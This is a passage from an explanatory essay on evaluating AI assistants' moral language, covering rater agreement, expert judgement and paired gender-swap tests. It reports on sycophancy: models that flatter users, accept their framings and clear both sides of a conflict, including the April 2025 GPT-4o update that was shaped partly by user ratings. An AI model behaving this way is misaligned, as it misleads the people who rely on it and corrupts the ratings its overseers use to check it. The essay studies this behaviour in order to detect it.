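In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher for quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer choosing between the two models on these ratings would have picked the sycophantic one, even though it left people less willing to apologise.

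Whether that is harmful depends on who was in the wrong. The first experiment relied on Reddit users' votes, and in the second nobody heard the other side, so some of the 800 may have been in the right. A woman whose boyfriend is angry that she changed her passcode probably shouldn't apologise, and an assistant that persuaded her to do so would be giving bad advice. Cheng and colleagues also measured what participants said they would do, and some participants may have apologised anyway.

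These experiments tested sycophancy, but one example in the paper is close to a defective concept. A user says, "I think I did something wrong", and the model answers, "You did what is right for you." The user was asking about how they had treated someone else, but the reply changes the meaning of "right" to what suited the user. A user who feels comforted has little reason to look for that change. Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, so its users saw less that might have made them doubt the answer.

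### More agreement, much the same ratings

If people reward agreement, one might expect the most agreeable assistant to get the best ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy and independent judgement ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, a second to be gently supportive, and a third to agree with users even at the expense of the facts. The fourth had no special instructions.

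All four versions answered about 53 or 54 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly when they were not challenged. They differed much more when a user had a view of their own. The table shows how often each version still gave the correct answer after a simulated user repeatedly challenged it, how often it accepted a user's assumptions without question, and how often it told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault.

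| Version | Correct after challenges | Accepted the user's assumptions | Cleared both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 20% | 19% |
| No special instructions | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Gently supportive | 45% | 59% | 41% |
| Strongly agreeable | 9% | 72% | 63% |

Of these faults, accepting a user's assumptions most resembles a defect in a concept. If the woman with the phone writes that she and her boyfriend "have a boundary issue", she has supplied the concept herself, and an assistant that accepts it will suggest ways to negotiate boundaries.

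Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. The objective version got the lowest ratings. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.7 for respect, against 4.5 for the strongly agreeable version, and 3.8 for satisfaction, against 4.4 for the version without special instructions. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the one without special instructions. A developer relying on these ratings would have had reason to avoid the version that questioned users most, but could not have distinguished a version that accepted half of users' assumptions from one that accepted nearly three-quarters.

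This doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the policy questions had no agreed answers. People may also have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its independence; the study could not separate the two. If tone was the problem, a developer could correct a user's concept without losing much approval. For example, an assistant could tell the woman that she has good reason to be upset and that "boundary issue" understates what her boyfriend is doing.

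The study also did not find that independence always led to better results. When another 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written, the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between groups. But a language model graded the emails, and the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

Ratings may also miss harm when both sides of a conflict consult the assistant separately. A woman might ask whether it is normal for her boyfriend to check her phone, and he might ask whether it is reasonable to expect openness from her. If the assistant reassures them both, each may give it a thumbs-up without seeing what it told the other.

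### Removing a fault that people dislike

Users can also approve of a text that has a fault they say they object to. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political issues. An AI model then wrote its own version from each person's rating, notes or paragraph, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their view. They edited it only 23 percent of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases. In just over half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better.

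Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident, and readers also found the text clearer and more informative. The writers liked the idea of seeming clearer, but on average they rated the acceptability of seeming more extreme at only 35 out of 100.

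This is less contradictory than it seems. Röttger and colleagues asked the writers about kinds of distortion in general, not about their own paragraphs. Someone can dislike seeming extreme without realising that a particular text makes them seem that way.

To test whether ignorance explained the result, the researchers recruited 669 new writers and warned some of them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. They described a specific fault rather than bias in general, but writers still had to find it in the paragraph.

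The researchers next tried to remove the exaggeration, in a study with 769 other writers. They had the AI produce several drafts of each paragraph and used the earlier readers' ratings to predict which draft would best match the strength of the writer's own opinion. Choosing that draft cut the exaggeration by more than half, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers also preferred the AI text less often, in 49 percent of cases, down from 59. The chosen drafts did less to make writers seem confident, clear and knowledgeable, effects that writers liked.

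Making someone sound more extreme is not a defect in a concept, but correcting a concept could involve the same trade-off. The woman may like the term "boundary issue" because it makes her problem sound manageable, but the term is flawed for the same reason. A developer who replaced it with a more accurate but less comforting description might see ratings fall and conclude that the new answer was worse.

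### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between user approval and its testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had made several changes to the model's training, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

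Before the release, OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

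The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon began posting examples of the model's flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Supporters of specialist review can point out that some experts sensed a problem when the ratings showed none. But these experts noticed a fault without diagnosing it, and people who favor ordinary users say lay people can do about as much. OpenAI describes the experts as experienced model designers, so the episode is little evidence of what a psychologist or a social worker would have found.

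The users in the trial seemed to like the update, and their approval helped persuade the company to release it. Supporters of ordinary users can still point to how quickly the public objected.

A model can get good average ratings and still draw a wave of complaints, because the average hides a small group of users who have found a fault. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people give the old version of a model a thumbs-up. After an update, 20 of them notice that the new version flatters them and switch to a thumbs-down, while 50 people who disliked the old version switch to a thumbs-up. Approval rises from 80 percent to 83. If the 20 post what they saw, other people can look for the same fault in their own conversations, but the approval rate doesn't reveal it. The argument that large numbers of users will find rare defects therefore depends on someone reading individual reports.

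If the update had made the model more likely to call surveillance "a boundary issue", it might have done just as well in the user trial and caused no outcry afterwards, because this is harder to show in a screenshot than flattery.

OpenAI said it would block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback. A volunteer could then explain, for example, that "boundary issue" seemed too mild for what her boyfriend was doing, which a thumbs-down could not convey.

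## Whether specialists judge better, and whether they agree

OpenAI's decision to give more weight to hands-on testing by experts makes sense only if experts judge an assistant's answers better than other people do. This is hard to check for a word like "abuse", because there is no agreed list of correct answers. Researchers therefore often measure how much the judges agree with one another, which is easier.

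### Agreement beyond chance

A simple count of agreements can overstate how much evaluators agree. If two people each label 5 percent of chatbot answers "victim-blaming" at random, they will agree on about 90 percent of the answers, because both say no to nearly all of them.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Its formula is α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>, where *D*<sub>o</sub> is the share of pairs of ratings that disagree, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the share that would disagree by chance, given how often the raters use each label. If raters disagree on 30 percent of pairs and would disagree on 50 percent by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.50, or 0.4, which means they disagree 40 percent less than they would by chance. The two random labellers score about 0, and a negative alpha means that raters disagree more than they would by chance.

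Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha measure of agreement, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. Agreement about value-laden language rarely reaches these levels. Trained coders reached only 0.36, for instance, when judging chatbot answers about technology-facilitated abuse.

### Biased wording in the news

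The most direct comparison of trained and untrained judges concerns loaded words in American news. For *MBIC*, Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) recruited 784 people through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person read 20 sentences, marked any words that seemed biased, and said whether each sentence was biased. About ten people judged each of the 1,700 sentences. For *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) then had eight trained annotators label the same sentences. Five of the eight later labeled 2,000 more.

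The eight trained annotators reached an alpha of 0.39 on whether a sentence was biased, and the five reached 0.40 over the full 3,700 sentences. The crowd workers reached 0.21, which the 2021 paper reports as Fleiss' kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance, and the 2022 paper reports as an alpha. The distinction hardly matters here. When every sentence has the same number of yes-or-no ratings, the two formulas differ only by a correction that becomes tiny with thousands of ratings, and the crowd supplied about 17,000.

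Trained annotators disagreed with each other less often than crowd workers did, but the gap is smaller than it sounds. Assuming chance disagreement is close to 50 percent, crowd workers disagreed on about 40 percent of pairs and trained annotators on about 30 percent.

The annotators were master's students in subjects such as data science and psychology, with at least six months' experience of work on media bias, and were not experts in the sense that a clinical psychologist is. For the first three weeks they met weekly to discuss and justify their labels. The researchers kept only labels that the annotators could explain, and discarded all of one annotator's work. Discussing cases and removing the weakest annotator would raise agreement even if nobody had become better at detecting bias.

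Politics accounts for some of the crowd's disagreement. Spinde and colleagues found that crowd workers, especially liberals, agreed more with people who shared their ideology. The trained annotators were told to take a neutral viewpoint, which is sensible if political differences are only noise. But judges trained to set their politics aside may agree more and still be slower to notice an answer that presents one side's interpretation of "fairness" as the only one.

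Hidden assumptions resemble defective concepts more than loaded words do, and judges seem to find them harder to judge. Spinde and colleagues cite an earlier set of news sentences labelled for overall bias, hidden assumptions and framing, on which annotators agreed slightly less than they would by chance (alpha = −0.05).

People with more experience may agree more with each other. For the study of visual aids that help readers find loaded words, three researchers who had done such work before labelled the test statements word by word. Hinterreiter reports an alpha of 0.47 for all three and 0.61 for the two most experienced, and concludes that experience improves agreement. This is weak evidence, because there are only three possible pairs, so the most experienced pair had a one-in-three chance of agreeing most even if experience made no difference. The figures also measure agreement on single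 words, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.39 and 0.40 for sentences.

All three researchers marked 119 words as biased. Another 97 had only two votes, and the team settled those by discussion. One was "curdling", in the phrase "a curdling economy". The team included it in the final list, so a lay reader who didn't mark it made an error by that standard, even though one of the researchers hadn't marked it at first either. Disagreement of this kind probably explains some of the lay readers' poor performance in that experiment.

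### Learning the project's definition

In the news study, crowd workers called 60 percent of the sentences biased, while trained annotators called 44 percent biased. The annotators' training included distinguishing bias from merely polarising language. In another project, however, more experienced judges found more of what they were looking for.

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) collects German texts that may contain "moralizing", which it defines as invoking moral values to justify a demand. The demand can be implicit. For example, a writer who says that women still earn less than men, although the constitution guarantees equality, is moralizing by this definition because the sentence implies that employers should pay women equally.

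Five people judged 150 passages using the same detailed instructions. Two student assistants with a few months on the project marked 23 and 24 percent as moralizing. The three experts, the project lead and two doctoral researchers whose time on the project ranged from one year to more than two, averaged 38 percent and agreed with one another more than the students did. Five language models averaged 59 percent.

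Becker and colleagues say the gap arises because everyday notions of moralizing are narrower than their definition. Expertise here meant familiarity with that definition, so a professor of ethics new to the project would have counted as a novice. The experts may have learned to notice demands that were really in the passages, or they may have learned what their colleagues call a demand, and either would explain why they agreed. Even the experts did not fully reproduce the project's own labels, which came from a longer review and counted 73 of the 150 passages (49 percent) as moralizing.

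A company could run into the same difficulty with "abuse". Suppose its reviewer guide lists fear as a requirement for abuse, and a manager trains ten people until they apply the guide consistently. If they read about a woman whose boyfriend checks her phone every night but doesn't frighten her, all ten will accept "a boundary issue" as a fair description. Their agreement score (alpha) will be close to 1, and adding a social worker who objects to that description would lower it.

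### More agreement, nearly as many misses

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tried to estimate how accurate judges are without assuming that any of them is right. They combined three existing collections in which people had marked whether a text expressed concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Trained coders had labelled tweets and Reddit comments, and crowd workers had labelled news. A statistical model treated each text's true label as unknown and estimated it together with each person's error rates, giving more weight to judges who often agreed with other reliable judges.

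The trained coders agreed with one another far more than the crowd did. On a measure that is twice the share of agreement minus one, they scored between 0.52 and 0.83, depending on the moral value, while the crowd scored between 0.33 and 0.44. Yet averaging the published error rates shows that the trained coders missed about 50 percent of the moral content and the crowd about 58 percent. The false alarm rates were 7 percent for the trained coders and 15 percent for the crowd, so the crowd raised about twice as many false alarms but missed only about a sixth more of the moral content.

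The groups read different texts, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, training roughly halved the false alarms, but trained people still missed half of the moral content. Such training would help a developer sort through many mistaken complaints, but would be much less useful for finding defects that nobody has reported.

Three language models missed only 19 percent on average, with false alarms at 16 percent. Skorski and Landowska had an independent expert examine some of the texts where a model had found much more moral content than the human judges, and the expert agreed with the model on most of them. But the estimated truth still comes from the judges' labels, so a mistake that nearly all of them make will look like a correct answer. People make this kind of mistake about concepts that pass for common sense.

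### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Singer and others have argued that philosophers' training makes them less likely to get confused about moral concepts. One way to test this is to change something that shouldn't affect their judgements and see whether it does.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which people read moral scenarios. In one pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, the only way to stop it is to push a person into its path. Readers who start with Push tend to judge Switch more harshly than those who start with Switch. Order affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as it affected those of two comparison groups, both in this pair and in scenarios about omissions and moral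 luck.

The principles that philosophers accepted afterwards also depended substantially on which case they had read first. One of these was the doctrine of the double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. This weakens the expectation that specialists will use such principles to correct a wavering reaction to a case.

Three years later, the same two researchers also tested framing. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) used a version of a problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, 72 percent of people chose the certain option when it was worded as "200 people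 will be saved", but only 22 percent did when it was worded as "400 people will die".

The wording swayed philosophers at least as much as academics in other fields. Philosophers who already knew about the problem did no better, and neither did those who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand or were experts on the issue. It also did not help when the researchers had them pause and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case.

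The disease case is closer to a defect in an assistant's wording than the boxcar cases are, because both descriptions of the disease are true, just as "checking in" and "checking up" can both be true of the same phone call. But it tests whether philosophers can resist a framing, not whether they could find one in somebody else's text.

### The defence of expertise

Philosophers who rely on their intuitions about cases argued that findings about ordinary people's biases need not apply to them. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, this "expertise defense" put the burden of proof on the experimenters, who then gave philosophers the same tests.

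A common reply to the results is that surveys measure quick reactions, while philosophers' real skill is building arguments over months and answering critics. That may well be right, and a short pause in an experiment doesn't reproduce that process. But the reply is less reassuring for an AI company, because a reviewer who reads sixty answers in an afternoon is also judging quickly, much like someone taking a survey.

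Another reply is that order effects can be reasonable, because someone who has just condemned pushing a person may judge flipping the switch more harshly to be consistent. But a philosopher who read the cases in the opposite order can be equally consistent and reach the opposite view of flipping the switch, so consistency doesn't show which judgement to trust.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that extraversion influenced judgements about free will even among people whose test results showed they knew the debate well. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers' moral intuitions sometimes differ from other people's without being more reliable. In a later and broader study, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and lay people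 for five well-known biases. The ethicists also showed some of these biases, but had a slight advantage over the lay people in some cases.

The experiment most relevant to defective concepts tested how people handle what words suggest. Most words suggest things that don't hold in every context, and understanding a sentence partly means ignoring the suggestions that don't fit. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, professional philosophers were better at this than psychology undergraduates, but they were no less prone to a related error, in which an unsuitable suggestion still affects how people understand a sentence and what they go on to think.

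The same could happen with "boundary". If a man says his boundary is that his girlfriend can't text other men, a philosopher may be quicker to see that he is making a rule for her, yet still find his demand a little more respectable because he called it a boundary.

### Advice that people prefer to an ethicist's

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

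The result is consistent with lay people being either good or poor judges of moral advice. They may have found a machine that does at least as well as a leading specialist, or they may have preferred a fluent adviser to a better one. Dillion and colleagues measured perceived expertise, which isn't enough to tell which happened. A newspaper columnist also has to interest readers who don't share the letter writer's problem, not only give good advice. And a preference for the chatbot's advice overall wouldn't show a developer whether raters had noticed how it used a particular word.

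Using experts instead of lay raters does not remove the problem, as the dispute over a test called MoReBench shows. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published the test in 2025, with 1,000 moral dilemmas and marking criteria written by professional philosophers. Even the best models did surprisingly badly. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that the low scores were partly due to the criteria.

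Under the test's own rules, the philosophers were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, without tying them to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed changes, which a second model reviewed. Together they rewrote 44 percent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

In the phone case, an answer that recommends a calm talk about boundaries would meet the general criterion "Considers the woman's privacy" but fail the narrower one, "Identifies the nightly checks as monitoring". A philosopher who wrote the narrower criterion might be imposing a favourite analysis, or might have identified exactly what was wrong. Making criteria more general removes both kinds of judgment, so higher scores don't show that the original criteria were mistaken.

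Models also did all the checking, rewriting and marking. After the changes, the very small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Perhaps small models reason about as well as large ones on these dilemmas, but the new criteria may have become so easy to meet that they don't distinguish the models.

Zhu and Lazar also had models write criteria. Those from three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of what the philosophers had included. In a closer comparison of 11 models with the philosophers on 100 dilemmas, points found only in the models' criteria outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' by more than two to one. The philosophers more often included consequences specific to the case, such as effects on someone's career or on an institution. The models' criteria more often covered balance, practical steps and a clear link between reasons and conclusion. More of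 the models' criteria also concerned deception or manipulation, 185 compared with the philosophers' 23.

Models may therefore be useful for making a checklist longer, and Zhu and Lazar suggest having them write criteria under human supervision. They also point out that nobody had given people the original task of analysing the dilemmas. Without that comparison, we can't tell from a score of 60 or 70 percent whether a model reasons worse than a person, or whether the philosophers would have met one another's criteria.

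### The same verdict for different reasons

Judges can also agree on an answer but disagree about what makes it right. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral scenarios to people and seven language models. Three people judged each scenario. For most kinds of scenario, the people and the models also chose reasons, such as harm, dishonesty or a broken promise, from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority's verdict 88 or 89 percent of the time.

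Their reasons matched much less often. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of reasons two judges shared by the number of distinct reasons they gave between them. If one judge cites harm and a broken promise, and another cites harm and disrespect, they share one of three reasons, so the overlap is 0.33. Between people and models, the average overlap was 0.35 for everyday wrongs and 0.24 for cases about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty.

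People did not overlap much with one another either, at 0.42 and 0.27, and an act can be wrong for several reasons at once, so a single mismatch between a person and a model means little. The models as a group leaned towards different reasons than people did, which is better evidence. In one case, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and is told, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models chose "morally wrong", which is true of stealing the car but doesn't explain why the thief still owes the toll.

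For everyday wrongs, the three leading models cited disrespect more often than people did (26 percent of reasons against 18), while people more often cited dishonesty and broken promises. Machidon and colleagues say that models often treat such wrongs as violations of boundaries or politeness. The fault in the phone case is very similar. A model might say, as the woman and a social worker would, that the boyfriend is behaving badly. But if its reason is that he has been disrespectful, it may suggest that he ask before he looks, which would leave his control over her intact.

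Five people with similar Central European backgrounds made all the human judgements, and the study did not compare lay people with specialists. A model's stated reasons may also differ from whatever produced its verdict. Still, a company that asks reviewers only whether an answer is acceptable could get excellent agreement from either group and never learn that the assistant's concept of what was unacceptable was wrong.

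### Scattered errors and shared ones

Having more judges can make up for a lack of training, up to a point. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one judge, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* judges as *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α). For biased wording, the average of ten crowd workers (α = 0.21) has a reliability of about 0.73, as does the average of four trained annotators (α = 0.40). A company that only wanted consistent labels could choose whichever group was cheaper.

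The formula assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. Averaging removes the effects of tiredness, carelessness and odd personal views, but it doesn't remove a mistake that the judges share. If most users find "boundary issue" a natural way to describe surveillance, asking a thousand of them instead of ten will only make the description look more certainly right. Reviewers who learned the same narrow definition of abuse will accept the description too, and because they agree with each other more than users do, their mistake is easier to take for knowledge.

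Specialists are therefore most useful where they know something that untrained judges don't. The evidence also gives some reason to expect fewer false alarms from them, but little reason to expect that framing will affect them less or that their agreement shows a verdict is correct. Ten trained reviewers may outvote the social worker who objects to "boundary issue", but if she can describe what happened when other women tried the calm talk, the developer can check her account rather than rely only on the vote.

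## Whether the defect shows in a single answer or only in comparison

A social worker who reads an assistant's answer about a man who checks his girlfriend's phone can assess whether it suits that couple, but she can't tell from it what the assistant would have said about a woman who checks her boyfriend's phone. Some defects consist entirely of differences between answers to similar cases. A judge might sentence one burglar to two years and another to three, both within the legal range, and only someone who compares hundreds of sentences would discover that the longer sentences go mostly to defendants from one ethnic group.

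*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model can slant its answers in ways that are "individually defensible", with a bias that is "only detectable in aggregate". For example, one report may say that a speech was well received but included controversial claims, and another that it included controversial claims but was well received. A writer who ends on the controversy for one party's speeches and on the applause for the other's is biased, but someone who read only one of the reports would find nothing to correct.

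Some defects show in a single answer. If a man checks his girlfriend's phone every night and punishes her when she objects, a specialist can tell from one answer that calling this "a boundary issue" is wrong. In borderline cases, where a sensible counsellor might say either "controlling" or "abuse", the defect shows only in comparison. Specialist training doesn't help a reader find it in a single answer, because each answer is acceptable and the fault lies in how the assistant chooses between them.

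### How to run a comparative test

A tester begins by choosing a concept and a feature that she thinks should not affect its use. Suppose she suspects that an assistant applies "abuse" more readily to men than to women. Before collecting answers, she should decide what counts as applying the concept, since an assistant can treat something as abuse without using the word, for example by recommending a helpline.

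She then writes matched cases. *Qistas* (2026), a fairness test whose developers registered its rules in advance, requires the two versions of a request to match character for character except in the chosen feature. Changing someone's gender usually means changing their name too, and a name can suggest other things. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of AI in emergency medicine, therefore ran extra versions that changed only the patient's gender or only the name. It also left out complaints such as pregnancy and prostate trouble, where a swap would make no medical sense. A test of "abuse" would need similar exclusions, such as the case of a man who hides his girlfriend's contraceptive pills.

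Even a careful gender swap can change two things at once. Si and colleagues found that models blamed male narrators more. They had models write each conflict with placeholders for the people and inserted the genders last. But in the scenarios about couples, every male narrator had a girlfriend and every female narrator had a boyfriend, so they can't separate harshness towards men from sympathy for mistreated women. In their scenarios about public conflicts, which left the other person's gender unstated, the gap in full blame was about 6 percentage points instead of 23, though those conflicts also differed in other ways.

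Writing four versions of each story, one for each combination of the two people's genders, solves this problem. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) does this with real disputes from an online forum. In one, a man is tired of finding his boyfriend's dried-out contact lenses around the home and has started dropping them on him. The researchers changed only the genders between versions.

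The tester also needs repeated answers, because an assistant may answer the same question differently each time. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), two wordings of a question produced different choices 7.0 percent of the time, while two identical requests did so 4.2 percent of the time. More than half of the apparent effect of rewording would therefore have appeared without it. But repeats don't replace a variety of cases. If a story contains an odd detail, all ten answers to it will reflect that detail, so 200 stories usually reveal more about a concept than 20 stories presented ten times each.

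The form of the question also affects the answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* reports that turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent in English, depending on the model. An assistant that answers "no" to "Is this abuse?" might still call the same conduct abuse when a user asks for advice, so the test should use the kind of question that users ask.

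Graders should not know which version of the question each answer came from, so words such as "he" and "girlfriend" must be replaced before grading. The grading rule must also be able to detect the defect. *TriEval* (2026) put pairs of questions to four models, changing only the demographic group mentioned. For one pair, Llama 3 described confidence, decisiveness and strategic thinking in one answer, and empathy, collaboration and communication in the other. Two other models divided the traits in a similar way. This looks like a stereotype, but the study recorded no bias for any of the three because both answers were positive.

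Finally, the tester checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain, and reads the pairs in which the answers differ.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester writes 200 stories about a partner who monitors, insults or isolates someone, each in one version with a male partner and one with a female partner. Suppose the assistant then says "abuse" in 124 of the male versions and 82 of the female versions.

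| | "Abuse" for the woman | Another word for the woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Abuse" for the man | 66 | 58 | 124 |
| Another word for the man | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Total | 82 | 118 | 200 |

In 126 pairs, the assistant treats both partners alike, so those pairs don't show the direction of any bias. In the other 74, it says "abuse" for only one of them. If gender made no difference, the tester would expect about 37 of these to go each way, but she finds that 58 go one way and 16 the other.

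McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how surprising that split is. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for the same purpose, to compare a model's answers to different versions of a question. The statistic is the square of the difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

(58 − 16)² / (58 + 16) = 1,764 / 74 ≈ 23.8

The assistant says "abuse" for 62 percent of the men and 41 percent of the women, a gap of 21 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 13 to 29. Chance alone would produce a test statistic above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and one as high as 23.8 about one time in a million.

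The test shows that the partner's gender affected the assistant's choice of word in stories like these, but not that it decided the choice in any particular pair. Sixteen pairs went the other way, and if chance is equally likely to favour either side, perhaps 16 of the 58 are also due to chance.

Reading the pairs that differ shows how much the choice of word matters. In some, the assistant may call a woman's conduct "controlling" but still give the man a helpline number. In others, it may tell him to plan a calm talk instead, and only these replies leave him with worse help.

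A user could try a small version of this test by swapping the genders in her own question. In the invented example, she would have a 29 percent chance of seeing "abuse" only for the man, an 8 percent chance of seeing it only for the woman, and a 63 percent chance of seeing no difference. Users who pooled their results might find the gap, as Twitter users did with cropped photos, but they would also need to post the swaps that showed no difference.

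### Partner violence in four versions

Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, ran a test similar to the invented one. They took 475 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice, wrote each in four gender versions, and asked four models whether each version described intimate partner violence, defined to include psychological harm. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers from three of the models. It omits Gemini 3 because the paper prints identical figures for that model on male and female same-sex couples across all ten questions, which looks like an error.

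| Person complaining, and partner | OpenAI's model | Grok 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, male partner | 16.2 | 19.7 | 31.1 |
| Man, female partner | 12.2 | 16.4 | 30.6 |
| Man, male partner | 17.1 | 19.9 | 36.3 |
| Woman, female partner | 14.8 | 16.1 | 40.1 |

OpenAI's model and Grok recognised violence less often when the partner was a woman, whether the person complaining was a man or a woman. That fits a general tendency to miss violence by women. Llama's results don't fit, since it answered "yes" most often when both people were women.

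The gaps in recognising violence between men with female partners and women with male partners are much smaller than in the invented example, at most 4 points, or 19 posts out of 475. But similar rates for one label can hide a difference in another. Llama identified violence about equally often in these two groups, but it identified an intent to exert power and control in 32 percent of the posts about male partners and 22 percent of those about female partners. A man using it might learn that his girlfriend's behaviour was violent without learning that it was part of a pattern of control.

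The differences between models are also larger than the difference any one model shows between the two kinds of mixed couple. Llama flagged violence in about twice as many posts as OpenAI's model did. If there is only one correct threshold for violence, at least one of these models has it wrong, but Prama and colleagues had no expert labels to show which was closer.

### Typical cases behind a word

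Such gaps may arise because a system's concept centres on a stereotyped typical case. Psychologists call typical cases prototypes; a red, round apple, for example, is closer to most people's prototype of an apple than a yellow one is. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir argue in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* that language models can expose these prototypes.

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. After "Apples are the color", it might give 70 percent to red, 25 percent to green and 5 percent to yellow. Rudolph and colleagues treat these probabilities as evidence about the prototype held by the community that wrote the training text. In an earlier study they cite, the early model GPT-2 continued "The man worked as" with "a car salesman" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute". Either sentence could be true of someone, but the stereotype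 becomes apparent when such continuations recur.

A tester could have an assistant write a thousand short stories about an abusive relationship, then count how often the abuser is a man, hits someone or drinks. Asking the assistant to define abuse would probably not reveal a skewed prototype. As Rudolph and colleagues point out, a concept may combine a definition with a prototype, and an assistant could give a gender-neutral definition while nearly all its stories were about violent husbands.

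These stories would be imperfect evidence about the public's concept. Training text may not represent everyday speech, though Rudolph and colleagues think it is probably a good approximation. A model can also exaggerate what it learns. Rudolph and colleagues describe a set of images in which cooking was 33 percent more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on those images increased the disparity to 68 percent. Developers have since trained assistants to avoid crude stereotypes, so the stories would reflect developers' corrections as well as the public's habits.

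### When a difference is justified

A paired test does not show which answer was right. In the 58 pairs, the assistant may have been too quick to accuse men, too slow to recognise abuse by women, or both. Settling that requires a judgement about each story, which could come from an expert audit or a panel.

The test also doesn't show whether the difference is justified. Suppose the assistant assumes that men who check their partners' phones are more dangerous than women who do. Women suffer partner violence more often than men, and a defender of the assistant might say it has simply learned this. Rudolph and colleagues distinguish three ways in which relying on a generalisation can amount to bias.

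That assumption might be false, in which case the assistant is inaccurate. It might be true only under certain conditions, for example where most women depend on their partners' income, and fail for a couple in which the woman earns more. Or it might be true nearly everywhere and still be unfair to an individual. Rudolph and colleagues give the example of Bob, who leaves Jan off a basketball team because women are shorter on average, though Jan may be tall or play very well. They don't conclude that developers must remove every such true generalisation from a model's output.

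A woman deciding whether to confront her boyfriend may want advice that reflects the average risk, but that risk is a poor reason to call him abusive for something the assistant would excuse in a woman. The assistant could mention the risk in its safety advice and still describe the same conduct with the same word for men and women.

### Paired prompts in developers' tests

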